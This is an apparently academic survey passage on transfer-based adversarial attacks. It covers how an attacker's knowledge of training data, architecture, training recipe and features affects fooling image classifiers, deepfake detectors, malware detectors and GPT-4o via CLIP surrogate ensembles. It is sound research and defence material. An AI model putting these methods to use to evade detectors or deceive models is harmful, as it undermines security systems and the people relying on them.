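Suciu and colleagues compared attackers who knew 70% and 100% of the training data. Richards and colleagues later varied the overlap in classes and the overlap in images separately. Each surrogate and each target learned half of a dataset's classes, and the two halves shared anywhere from almost none to all of their classes. Within the shared classes, the two models shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images. When the models shared all their classes but no images, the attacker had new samples from the same source as the target's training data.

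The surrogate and target always had the same architecture and the same number of training images. The attacker took up to 1,000 gradient steps within a budget of 0.3 per pixel and made no queries. Richards and colleagues measured success by how far the target's accuracy fell, and averaged five runs for each combination.

The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A positive number means attackers with more overlap tended to do better. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

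| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, attackers with none of the target's images did better than attackers with all of them. On CIFAR-100, sharing more classes with the target tended to lower the attacker's success rate. Results on Mini-ImageNet came closest to the expected pattern, but an attacker with half the classes and 75% of the images succeeded 35% of the time, more often than with any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals.

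The correlations do not measure the size of the effects, and overlap in classes is not fully separate from overlap in images. The percentage of shared images applies only to the shared classes, so two models with few classes in common have few images in common even at "100%". The perturbation budget was also nearly ten times 8/255, the budget at which almost all perturbations in Crawford and colleagues' tests affected other networks. With a smaller budget, having the target's exact training images might have been more useful.

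Results varied most from run to run when the models shared few classes, so an attacker who gets only one attempt can't rely on the average. This is partly because an untargeted attack pushes the input towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach on the surrogate. If the surrogate has classes for beagles and basset hounds, the attack may push an image of a beagle towards the basset hound class. A target with no basset hound class may still classify the image as a beagle.

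Richards and colleagues avoid this with a masked attack. At each step, the program hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and computes the change to the image. It does this for 100 different selections and averages the changes, so the result can't depend heavily on any one class. With this attack, the number of shared classes hardly affected success on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, but sharing more images consistently helped. An attacker can also get a rough lower bound on his chances by running the masked attack between two of his own models that share few classes and no images.

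In a further test, both the surrogate and the target had adversarial training. Under attack, these targets were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and the difference was larger when the models shared fewer classes. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to attacks built on the defender's own classes. But the attacks reduced accuracy less than they did without adversarial training, so some of the difference probably arose because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images.

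Fresh samples had also been enough to fool many targets in the 2016 within-technique test and in Demontis and colleagues' experiments on digits.

### Data from another source

A real attacker is unlikely to draw samples from the developer's own dataset. Alecci and colleagues designed a set of attack scenarios, called DUMB, that vary whether the attacker's dataset source, model architecture and class balance each match the target's. This gives eight cases.

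| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Model pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | 24 |
| C2 | same | same | different | 72 |
| C3 | same | different | same | 48 |
| C4 | same | different | different | 144 |
| C5 | different | same | same | 24 |
| C6 | different | same | different | 72 |
| C7 | different | different | same | 48 |
| C8 | different | different | different | 144 |

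An attacker may be in C1 because of a leak, or because he and the developer both chose the standard dataset and model. C2 can arise when the developer rebalances a public dataset to improve performance, and C3 when the developer picks a model that fits the available hardware. C8 is the worst case for the attacker. Except in C1, he doesn't know which case he is in.

Alecci and colleagues tested three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google, averaging about 14,000 images per set, and kept 10,000 after removing duplicates and unsuitable images. From each set they made four training sets, in which the smaller class accounted for 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the images. They then fine-tuned three image networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, on each training set, producing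 72 models.

The researchers used seven attacks that need a surrogate and six simple edits that don't, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. They tuned each attack to fool the surrogate as often as possible while keeping a standard similarity score of at least 0.4, where 1 means identical, which allowed clearly visible changes. They ran 12,960 tests in all, with 300 altered images per set.

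The strongest attack was usually TIFGSM, the only one of the seven designed specifically to transfer. On the men-and-women task, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight cases. All the attacks did better when the architectures matched (C1, C2, C5 and C6), and Alecci and colleagues describe them as almost unsuccessful when the architectures differed. Two of the four cases with matching architectures involve data from the other search engine, so a different data source apparently reduced the attacks' success much less than a different architecture did.

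That is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result, in which shared images mattered and shared layer sizes did not. One likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a published model instead of random weights, so a surrogate and target with the same architecture probably started from the same weights. If so, the attacker in C5 knew much more than the architecture. The same people also checked both data sources by hand, which made them more alike than an attacker's and a developer's data would usually be.

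In C1 the surrogate and target are the same trained model, so the attack is white-box. The study has no case in which the attacker matches the target in all three respects and lacks only its weights, so the fall in success from C1 to C5 reflects both the loss of the weights and the change of data source. Comparing C2 with C6, or C3 with C7, isolates the effect of the data source better.

Alecci and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that the data source matters, but the test compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the difference between them doesn't measure how a mismatch affects transfer. On the men-and-women task, attacks on the Google-trained models were more successful, possibly because those models were less accurate to begin with.

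How well attacks transferred depended heavily on the task. They transferred poorly between the bicycle models, which had almost perfect scores on clean images, and well between the men-and-women models, which scored lower. Alecci and colleagues suggest that less accurate models are easier to fool, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

Class balance had a clearer effect. When the smaller class made up 20% of the target's training set, TIFGSM always made the target mistake members of that class for the larger one, regardless of the surrogate's balance. Making the target mistake members of the larger class for the smaller one was extremely difficult. Malware and spam are often the smaller class in real training sets, so the imbalance may help an attacker who wants malicious inputs to pass as harmless. The attacker may know about the imbalance without having any of the training data.

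The simple edits were less effective overall, but they did better than a surrogate-based attack in 79 of 336 comparisons for bicycles, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. In most of these cases, the surrogate and the target had different architectures. An attacker with a badly matched surrogate may therefore do better with a simple edit such as a black square, which requires no knowledge of the training data.

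VGG was the easiest of the three networks to fool with adversarial examples made on the other two. It was also the largest, which fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that complex targets are more vulnerable. The evidence on surrogates is less clear. Alecci and colleagues call ResNet, the smallest network, the most effective surrogate, but they also describe its success rates as relatively low and conclude that simple surrogates are not always best.

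### DUMB and deepfake detectors

Marchiori, Alecci and others from the original team extended DUMB to adversarially trained models in 2025. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the framework to five deepfake detectors (deepfakes are images or videos in which AI has altered or generated a face). They kept the classes balanced, which left four cases. Their attacks could change each pixel by at most 9/255, a much smaller limit than in the original study.

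| Attack | C1 | C3 | C5 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient attack | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| FPBA, designed to fool detectors of fake images | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

The best attack reached 89.8% in C3, where the attacker had the exact training set but the wrong detector. The attacker also had the target's training data in C5 and C7, despite their names. All the detectors, including the surrogates, were trained on one public collection, FaceForensics++. For C5 and C7, Serrano and colleagues took the images to be attacked from a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2, but did not train any surrogates on it.

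In C5 the attacker also had the target's weights, since the surrogate and target were the same model. Strangely, he did no better than the attacker in C7, who had a different detector, and the study doesn't explain why. Every attacker in the experiment had the defender's data distribution, so it didn't test Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can do serious damage without it. A success rate of about 50% is also hard to interpret, because a detector guessing at random between two answers would be wrong half the time. Even without an attack, the detectors were considerably worse at separating real from fake images in the second collection.

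The results show more about the effect of the defender's data. Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on adversarial examples from all three attacks and all five models. The average success rate across the three attacks fell from 85.7% to 5.2% in C1 and from 68.7% to 6.2% in C3, but rose slightly in C7, from 55.8% to 57.0%. Adversarial training thus protected the detectors against attacks using images like those in their training set, but an attacker with a different kind of image could largely bypass it.

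### No classes in common

An attacker who has only a model for another task can still attempt an untargeted attack, because the labels don't have to match. Alecci and colleagues cite work by Naseer and colleagues in which perturbations computed on paintings, cartoons or medical images transferred to ImageNet classifiers. A targeted attack is harder because the surrogate has no output for the label the attacker wants.

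In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) use a related class instead. The attacker first sends the target some ordinary images from each of the surrogate's classes and records the labels. If a target with no lizard class labels most lizards as snakes, he can use "lizard" as a proxy for "snake". To make the target label a photograph of a monkey as a snake, he alters the photograph so that the surrogate classifies it as a lizard. This step needs no queries, but the first one does, so the attack is not quite zero-query. The proxies were mostly intuitive, so an attacker might be able to guess them. They also stayed much the same when the target's architecture changed.

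For two of their tests, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the targets. The attacker thus had images from the same source as the targets' training data, but none from the targets' classes. In the first test, the surrogates and targets each had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. In the second, the surrogates had all the dogs, and the targets had all the cats and most of the vehicles. A third test used ImageNet surrogates against models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, so the source differed as well. A few ImageNet and Places365 classes overlapped, but the Places365 examples in the table below are not among them.

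The attacker used two or three surrogates together, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The targets had classified all the starting images correctly. The table gives average results for some of the best and worst proxies.

| Test | Label wanted | Proxy | Target made any error | Target gave the wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related classes | terrier or retriever | spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
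| Related classes | large vehicle | small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Related classes | large vehicle | boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Less related classes | large vehicle | train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Less related classes | fungus | fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | campsite | mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | hot spring | geyser | 83.7% | 6.6% |

Knowledge of the labels mattered much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. An attacker with a good proxy often got the label he wanted. With a bad proxy, he still caused an error more than half the time in these examples, but almost never the one he wanted. A close match on clean images did not guarantee success, since the target had classified many boats as large vehicles too.

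These rates come from an attack that makes the surrogate's internal layers respond as they would to the proxy class. For every proxy, an attack on the surrogate's final output produced the wanted label no more than 14% of the time on average. Inkawhich and colleagues compare their best results with success rates of about 50% in standard ImageNet tests, where the models share all their data and labels. But getting a model to output a chosen label is easier with 15 broad classes than with ImageNet's 1,000, so the comparison doesn't show that shared labels are useless.

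The starting image also mattered. With "lizard" as the proxy, the targets classified 84% of altered monkey images as snakes, but only 32% of altered clothing images. An attacker can therefore make up for some missing knowledge by choosing the starting image or by querying the target further. When the wanted label was the weasel family and the proxy was "monkey", 1,000 queries raised the success rate from 24% to 81%. A search with the same number of queries but no surrogate reached 30%.

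### A handful of images

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) considered what they call a no-box setting, where the attacker can't query the target and has neither a large dataset nor a model trained on one. The attacker has at most 20 images, in two classes, including the one to be altered.

A classifier trained in the usual way on 20 images mostly memorises them, and adversarial examples made with it transfer badly. Li and colleagues instead train an autoencoder, a network that takes in one image and produces another. They pick one image from each of the two classes as a prototype and train the network to output that prototype for every image in the class. To do this, the network has to learn what distinguishes the two classes. The attacker then alters an image so that the network's output moves away from the right prototype and towards the wrong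 one.

Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet images by up to 0.1 per pixel and tested them on eight networks trained on the full ImageNet training set. The table shows the networks' average accuracy, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Surrogate | Training images | Average accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Autoencoder that reproduces its input | 20 | 57.78% |
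| Autoencoder that turns rotated images upright | 20 | 45.35% |
| Autoencoder trained on several pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the targets' own training set | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

Changing how the surrogate learned from the same 20 images lowered the targets' accuracy by 50 percentage points. The best of these surrogates did slightly better on average than one trained on all the targets' data. However, the attacker with 20 images used an extra stage designed to improve transfer, while the attacker with the full training set used only an ordinary iterated attack, so the comparison doesn't show that the other 1.2 million images were useless. The 20 images also came from the right domain and had correct labels, although the attacker didn't need to know the target's other classes.

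The budget, about 25/255, was also large. Li and colleagues tried a smaller one against Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition system, which had identified all the unaltered photographs correctly. They trained each surrogate on ten photographs of two people and compared these surrogates with a face-recognition model trained on millions of images. At a budget of 0.1, the two kinds of surrogate were almost equally effective, reducing the system's accuracy to 15.40% and 14.29% respectively. At 0.08, the surrogates trained on ten photographs were less effective, reducing accuracy to 33.67%, compared with 21.85% for the model trained on millions.

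## What knowledge of the architecture and learning algorithm is worth

An attacker with data must still choose a model to train on it, often without knowing which one the developer chose. Earlier results conflict on how much matching the developer's choice matters. Sharing layer sizes made no visible difference in the 2013 experiments. Sharing an architecture made a large difference in Alecci and colleagues' tests, but the matching models there had probably also started from the same weights. Tests on ImageNet are clearer because they compare many architectures trained on the same photographs. In most of them, the attacker has the target's training data but lacks its architecture or training recipe.

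### Five ImageNet networks in 2016

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first extensive transfer tests on large image networks. They downloaded three versions of ResNet, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and two networks of other designs, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They altered 100 photographs that all five networks had classified correctly, so every error they counted came from the attack. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is large, since current tests often limit the change to any one pixel to 16.

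Untargeted examples made on one network fooled each of the others between 61% and 95% of the time. Examples made on one ResNet fooled another ResNet 81% of the time on average, as did examples made on VGG-16, but examples made on GoogLeNet fooled the ResNets only 63% of the time. An attacker who knew that the target was a ResNet could have avoided GoogLeNet, but would have done no better with a ResNet than with VGG-16.

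Targeted attacks almost never transferred. They always produced the wanted label on the surrogate but did so at most 4% of the time on another network, and larger perturbations didn't help. To see why, Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded the label each network gave at every point. All five networks gave the correct label in nearly the same region, so an untargeted example that left one network's region usually left the others' too. But no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels across that plane. A single gradient step therefore has little chance of reaching a particular label, even on the surrogate.

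Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once and used the fifth as the target.

| Target | Relatives of the target among the surrogates | Target gave the wanted label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | two | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | two | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | two | 46% |
| VGG-16 | none | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | none | 11% |

These perturbations were larger, at about 30 per pixel, but larger perturbations had not helped when only one surrogate was used, so most of the improvement probably came from using several. Targeted attacks seem to have worked better when the surrogates included networks related to the target, although the two targets without related surrogates may have been harder to push toward a chosen label. Untargeted examples made on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with smaller perturbations of about 17 per pixel.

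The researchers also sent targeted examples to Clarifai's commercial image classifier without knowing its architecture, training data or list of labels. Of the examples made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 18% received a label close to the target. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. These figures are approximate because the researchers judged by eye which labels were close enough.

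### Convolutional networks and transformers

All five networks in the 2016 study are convolutional. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Wang and colleagues compared attacks on both types in 2026, using 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. In every row of the table but the last, the surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the results are averaged for three convolutional targets and four transformers. In the last row, the surrogate was the transformer ViT, and the averages cover four convolutional targets and three other transformers.

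| Surrogate | Attack | Error on convolutional targets | Error on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Iterated gradient sign | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| ResNet-50 | The same, with momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| ResNet-50 | MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | ATT, designed for transformers | 70.1% | 75.0% |

The momentum attack adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, so a quirk in the surrogate's loss at one point has less influence on the direction. MEF looks for a perturbation where the surrogate's loss is high and stays high nearby in every direction. OPS computes gradients on many randomly transformed and slightly perturbed versions of the image. All three make the perturbation depend less on the details of one surrogate, which fits the earlier findings that perturbations from smoother surrogates transfer better.

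Using the wrong type of architecture more than halved the attacker's success rate with the momentum attack, but lowered it by about four percentage points with OPS. Knowing the architecture therefore helps an attacker with a weak method much more than one with a strong method. Transfer from ViT to convolutional networks was also nearly as good as transfer to other transformers, so the gap in the first few rows does not always occur between the two types.

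The lowest figures may include very little transfer, because they also count any images that the target gets wrong without an attack.

Attacks have improved even more for targeted examples. An attack called L2T searches for useful combinations of image transformations as it runs. With 300 steps on a single ResNet-50, it made the four transformers output the attacker's chosen label between 41.5% and 93.6% of the time. The rates of 4% or less in 2016 were mostly due to the methods of the time.

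Any estimate of how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker therefore depends on using a good attack. Zhao and colleagues found in 2023 that published comparisons of attacks are often unfair, which makes them a poor guide to which attacks are good. When Wang and colleagues ran the attacks under the same conditions, some newer ones did worse than older ones of the same type. VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients around the current image, caused an average error of 52.7% across 13 models, including the surrogate and five defences. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, caused average errors of only 36.3% and 39.9%.

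The choice of baseline can make a new attack look better than it is. Attacks that transform the image often beat those that only change how the gradient is used, so beating a gradient method doesn't show that a new transformation attack improves on older ones. Two transformation attacks, LPM and MaskBlock, caused average errors of 39.7% and 41.8%, less than the 49.6% caused by DIM, the earliest attack of this type. Many recent attacks also compute gradients on multiple copies of each image, so part of their advantage may come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within each type and reporting how much computation they use.

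### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can hedge by attacking a set of different models, called an ensemble. If he has T surrogates, f₁ to f_T, and wants the label t, he looks for an altered image x that minimises the average loss

(1/T) · Σᵢ ℓ(t, fᵢ(x))

while staying within the perturbation budget. For an untargeted attack, he maximises the average loss for the correct label instead.

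The 2016 study averaged the models' probabilities before computing the loss, so fooling a resistant surrogate reduces the loss less than it would if the models' separate losses were averaged. If three surrogates give the wanted label a probability of 0.99 and a fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.745, and the loss is −log 0.745, or 0.29. Averaging the four separate losses gives 1.16, nearly all of it from the fourth surrogate. An attack that minimizes the average loss can therefore reduce it much further by fooling that surrogate as well. This difference may help explain why some networks in the 2016 ensembles did not give the wanted label even though the attacker targeted them directly.

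Averaging reduces whatever is peculiar to one surrogate, as in the earlier example in which each model's gradient had a common part and an individual part. If the individual part is s times as long as the common part, averaging T gradients shrinks it to s/√T. The cosine between the average and the target's gradient is then

cos θ = 1 / √((1 + s²/T) · (1 + s²))

With s = 1, as in that example, using 64 surrogates instead of one raises the cosine only from 0.50 to 0.70. With s = 10, it raises the cosine from 0.01 to 0.06, a more than sixfold increase. Adding surrogates therefore raises the cosine by a larger factor when the models have less in common.

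Large image networks seem to be closer to the second case. Liu and colleagues found that the cosines between their five networks' gradients were all close to zero. The gradients may still have had something in common. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.0026 in size, and a cosine of 0.01 would be nearly four times that.

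A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how success grows with the size of the ensemble. They collected 64 surrogates, including convolutional networks and transformers, and used random sets of 1 to 64 of them to make targeted examples from 100 photographs. The budget was 8/255, and the seven targets included Swin transformers and two families of convolutional network, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The success rate roughly followed

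success rate = α · log T + C

where α depends mainly on the target's architecture, and C also varies with the label wanted and the attack settings. Under this formula, every doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate succeeded 10% of the time and two succeeded 15% of the time, 64 would succeed 40% of the time, and going from 32 to 64 would add as much as going from one to two.

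The formula can't hold indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, the researchers had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the pattern, because the success rate quickly reached its maximum with larger budgets. Their mathematical argument that more surrogates should help assumes that the surrogates and the target are drawn independently from one population of models. They acknowledge that this is not strictly true of networks pretrained on ImageNet. Results for small ensembles also varied greatly depending on which models were drawn.

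Part of the gain may come from variety instead of number, since a larger random set is more likely to include a relative of the target, such as another transformer when the target is a Swin. Wang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of members matters. Using the momentum attack on four convolutional networks instead of one raised the untargeted error on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%, and on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%. But when they used a plain ensemble attack for targeted examples, each of the four transformers gave the target label less than 1% of the time, although the attack nearly always succeeded on three of the convolutional networks.

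Simple averaging also works less well as the ensemble grows. In the scaling study, the average gradient under the momentum attack shrank towards zero as surrogates were added, which Liu and colleagues attribute to gradients pointing in conflicting directions. The momentum attack still did better with more surrogates, but the logarithmic pattern appeared only with attacks that reduce this conflict, for example by favouring perturbations on which the surrogates' gradients agree.

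The same study attacked commercial chat models that can describe images. The attacker used 12 public CLIP models, which are trained to match images with their captions, and altered each photograph so that these models represented it more like an image of something else. With a budget of 16/255, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the target object 99% of the time for a cat, 89% for a deer and 52% for a car. With a budget of 8/255, the rates fell to 58%, 40% and 22%. The attacker needed neither the architecture nor the training data of the chat models, all from 2024, but the success rate depended heavily on the object and the budget.

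An attacker who can query the target can also use a large ensemble to start a search. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports higher targeted success with 20 surrogates than with 10 or 4. Because queries guide that attack, its success rates aren't directly comparable with those of zero-query ensembles.

### The training recipe

Models with the same architecture can differ in how hard they are to fool, depending on how they were trained. Wang and colleagues note that the software library torchvision has published new weights for its ResNets, trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and that these networks are harder to fool than the old versions. An attacker who knows only that the target is a ResNet-50 doesn't know which version he faces. Adversarial training can make a much larger difference.

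It is less clear whether an attacker should use an adversarially trained surrogate. Surrogates trained on mildly perturbed images can produce more transferable examples than ordinary surrogates do. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes a model smoother, meaning its gradient changes less from one point to the next, and this helps transfer. But it can also make the gradient less similar to those of other models, possibly because the perturbed training images differ from natural ones. Adversarial training may therefore help the attacker only if the perturbations are small.

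*Defense That Attacks* tests mild adversarial training on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255. The surrogates were small networks of four designs (DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ViT), each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. The attacker altered 2,000 photographs by up to 16/255.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether developers should disclose their defences. The study tested nine attacks on a total of 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist attacks, and the study used RobustBench's attack budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

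The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost. The ranges for Fenaux and colleagues cover their three defended surrogates, with losses averaged over all nine attacks.

| Surrogate and target | *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 45.4 | 33.2 | 71.4 |
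| Defended surrogate, ordinary target | 51.7 | 5.4 to 8.2 | 14.7 to 22.2 |
| Ordinary surrogate, defended target | 16.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Defended surrogate, defended target | 51.2 | 3.4 to 4.4 | 7.2 to 9.0 |

Both studies found that defended surrogates work better against defended targets, as Suya and colleagues had found on a smaller scale. With VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, switching from an ordinary to a defended surrogate increased the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10's defended targets from 3.4 to as much as 17.2 points. The studies disagree about ordinary targets. *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained surrogates work better against these too, but in the other study, choosing one would usually have made the attack much less effective.

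The strength of the adversarial training could explain this. A perturbation budget of 2/255 is mild, and developers who want to rank high on RobustBench have reason to train for the larger budgets used there. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the attacker would lose more from the reduced gradient similarity of those stronger defences than he would gain from their smoothness.

The attack budgets also differed. In *Defense That Attacks*, the attacker could change each pixel by eight times the amount used in training, so the surrogate had little chance of resisting. Fenaux and colleagues allowed only a quarter of that budget on ImageNet. A strongly defended surrogate can withstand many perturbations of that size, and examples that don't fool the surrogate are unlikely to fool another model.

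The choice of surrogates may have contributed too. *Defense That Attacks* compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures, whereas Fenaux and colleagues took their ordinary surrogates from the papers that introduced the attacks or from a set of default models, and chose defended surrogates by their robustness. Their two groups may therefore differ in more than their defences. Separating these explanations would require varying the training budget and the attack budget independently on the same architectures.

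The results of LGV, one of the nine attacks, support the idea that the surrogate's training matters. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting series of models. With the median and best defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, it made ordinary targets misclassify 91.9% and 95.5% of images respectively, while no other attack exceeded 33% with either surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training, which includes no adversarial examples, removes the surrogate's robustness.

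Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a defended surrogate's robustness is related to its usefulness to the attacker. They chose ten defended CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and used each to attack all the other defended models. They found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 for the nine attacks and concluded that robustness is not a significant factor. But with ten surrogates, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

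This result also doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. They started with no adversarial training and then added a little, while every surrogate in this test already had a defence. If a surrogate's usefulness first rises with robustness and then falls, the linear correlation across defended models could be close to zero even though robustness matters.

Knowing the target's architecture can change which training recipe the attacker should use. The table shows the accuracy of some ordinary targets in *Defense That Attacks*, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

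| Surrogate and target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 on DenseNet201 | 8.45% | 11.95% |
| EfficientNet-B0 on EfficientNet-B7 | 14.35% | 22.90% |
| ViT-Tiny on ViT-Base | 33.90% | 39.45% |
| DenseNet121 on ResNet152 | 17.30% | 11.35% |
| EfficientNet-B0 on ViT-Base | 43.85% | 29.65% |
| ViT-Tiny on ResNet152 | 34.60% | 22.65% |

Ordinary training works better in the first three rows, where the surrogate is a smaller relative of the target, while adversarial training helps in the last three, where the designs are unrelated. Across all 32 pairs with an ordinary target, the adversarially trained surrogate did better in 27. The pattern isn't exact, since MobileNet surrogates benefited from adversarial training even against another MobileNet. But an attacker may do better with an ordinary model from the target's family if they know the family,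 and with a mildly robust model if they don't.

*Defense That Attacks* attributes the difference to which image features the models use. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on scattered details such as feather texture. Perturbations that disturb whole parts of an object might affect many architectures, while those that disturb texture might affect only closely related ones. The pictures illustrate this explanation but don't test it. The attack budget was also large enough to disturb features that people can see, so the explanation may not apply to smaller perturbations.

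An attacker can also improve transfer by changing how the surrogate is trained, without learning anything about the target. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a method called DRA fine-tuned a ResNet-50 surrogate so that its gradients better reflected how images of each class are distributed. The error on ViT was 75.3%, compared with 14.5% for the plain momentum attack using an unmodified ResNet-50. On an adversarially trained target, the error was 70.8%, compared with 40.6%.

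## What knowledge of the input features and preprocessing is worth

Every attacker discussed so far has known the target's true feature set, X. This requires no inside information when the features are just pixels. An attacker facing a malware, fraud or network-traffic detector may have to guess which measurements the developer computes, and X̂ denotes this guessed feature set.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes further differences between images and the inputs of security software. Changing a pixel's colour always leaves a valid picture, but changing one instruction in a malicious program may stop it from working. Many of a program's features also have no natural notion of a small change. For example, replacing a call to the Windows function that writes a file with one that reads a file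 is neither a smaller nor a larger change than replacing it with one that edits system settings. And while every pixel is equally easy to change, some program features are much easier to change than others. An attacker can easily append text to the end of a program file, but adding function calls takes special tools.

### Separating what an attacker sees from what he can change

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give their model its name:

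- Features: which of the target's features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: what he knows about the learning algorithm, including its architecture and weights.
- Instances: which labelled training examples he has.
- Leverage: which features he can change.

The first three cover the same ground as X, f, w and D in Demontis and colleagues' notation. Leverage is a limit on what the attacker can do, so he may know a feature perfectly and still be unable to change it. For example, a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may use both tweets and official vulnerability databases. An attacker can read both but can only write tweets. He may also change a secret feature indirectly without knowing that it exists.

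Suciu and colleagues argue that earlier research tested the wrong kind of secrecy, because most transfer studies hid the target's algorithm from the attacker, whereas security companies often rely on hiding features. A commercial malware detector might combine well-known features, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score.

The linear approximation from earlier gives a rough idea of what hidden features cost. Suppose the attacker can work with only a subset S of the features, and g_S is the part of the target's input gradient that belongs to them. With a Euclidean budget of ε, his gain is at most

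gain ≤ ε · ‖g_S‖

If all the slopes are the same size and S contains 36% of the features, the bound is √0.36, or 60%, of the white-box gain. If ε instead limits the change to each feature separately, the bound is 36%. The bound is the same whether the other features are hidden from the attacker or he knows them but can't change them. But hiding them weakens the attack further, because he also has to train his surrogate without them, and it may then give the wrong weights to the features he does know.

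### An evasion test on digits

Suciu and colleagues first applied their model to an existing targeted attack on an MNIST network with 98.95% accuracy. The attack, JSMA, changes a few pixels by a lot instead of all pixels by a little. It gives each pixel i a score based on two slopes. Let a be the effect of raising the pixel on the output for the wanted digit, and b its total effect on the outputs for the other nine. The score is

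S[i] = 0 if a < 0 or b > 0, and a · |b| otherwise

The attacker raises the pixels with the highest scores until the surrogate outputs the target digit or he reaches the limit on how many pixels he can change. Suciu and colleagues ran 100 attacks in each of 11 settings. The last column of the table counts all 100 attacks, including those that failed on the surrogate.

| Attacker's limitation | Perceived success | Actual success |
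|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| Sees only the central 32% of the image | 67% | 3% |
| Sees only the central 62% of the image | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has half as many units in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| Has 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Has 80% of the training images plus new ones, 45,000 in all | 90% | 18% |
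| Has 80% of the training images plus new ones, 50,000 in all | 96% | 19% |
| Changes count only in the central 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Changes count only in the central 41% | 80% | 34% |
| Changes count only in the central 62% | 80% | 80% |

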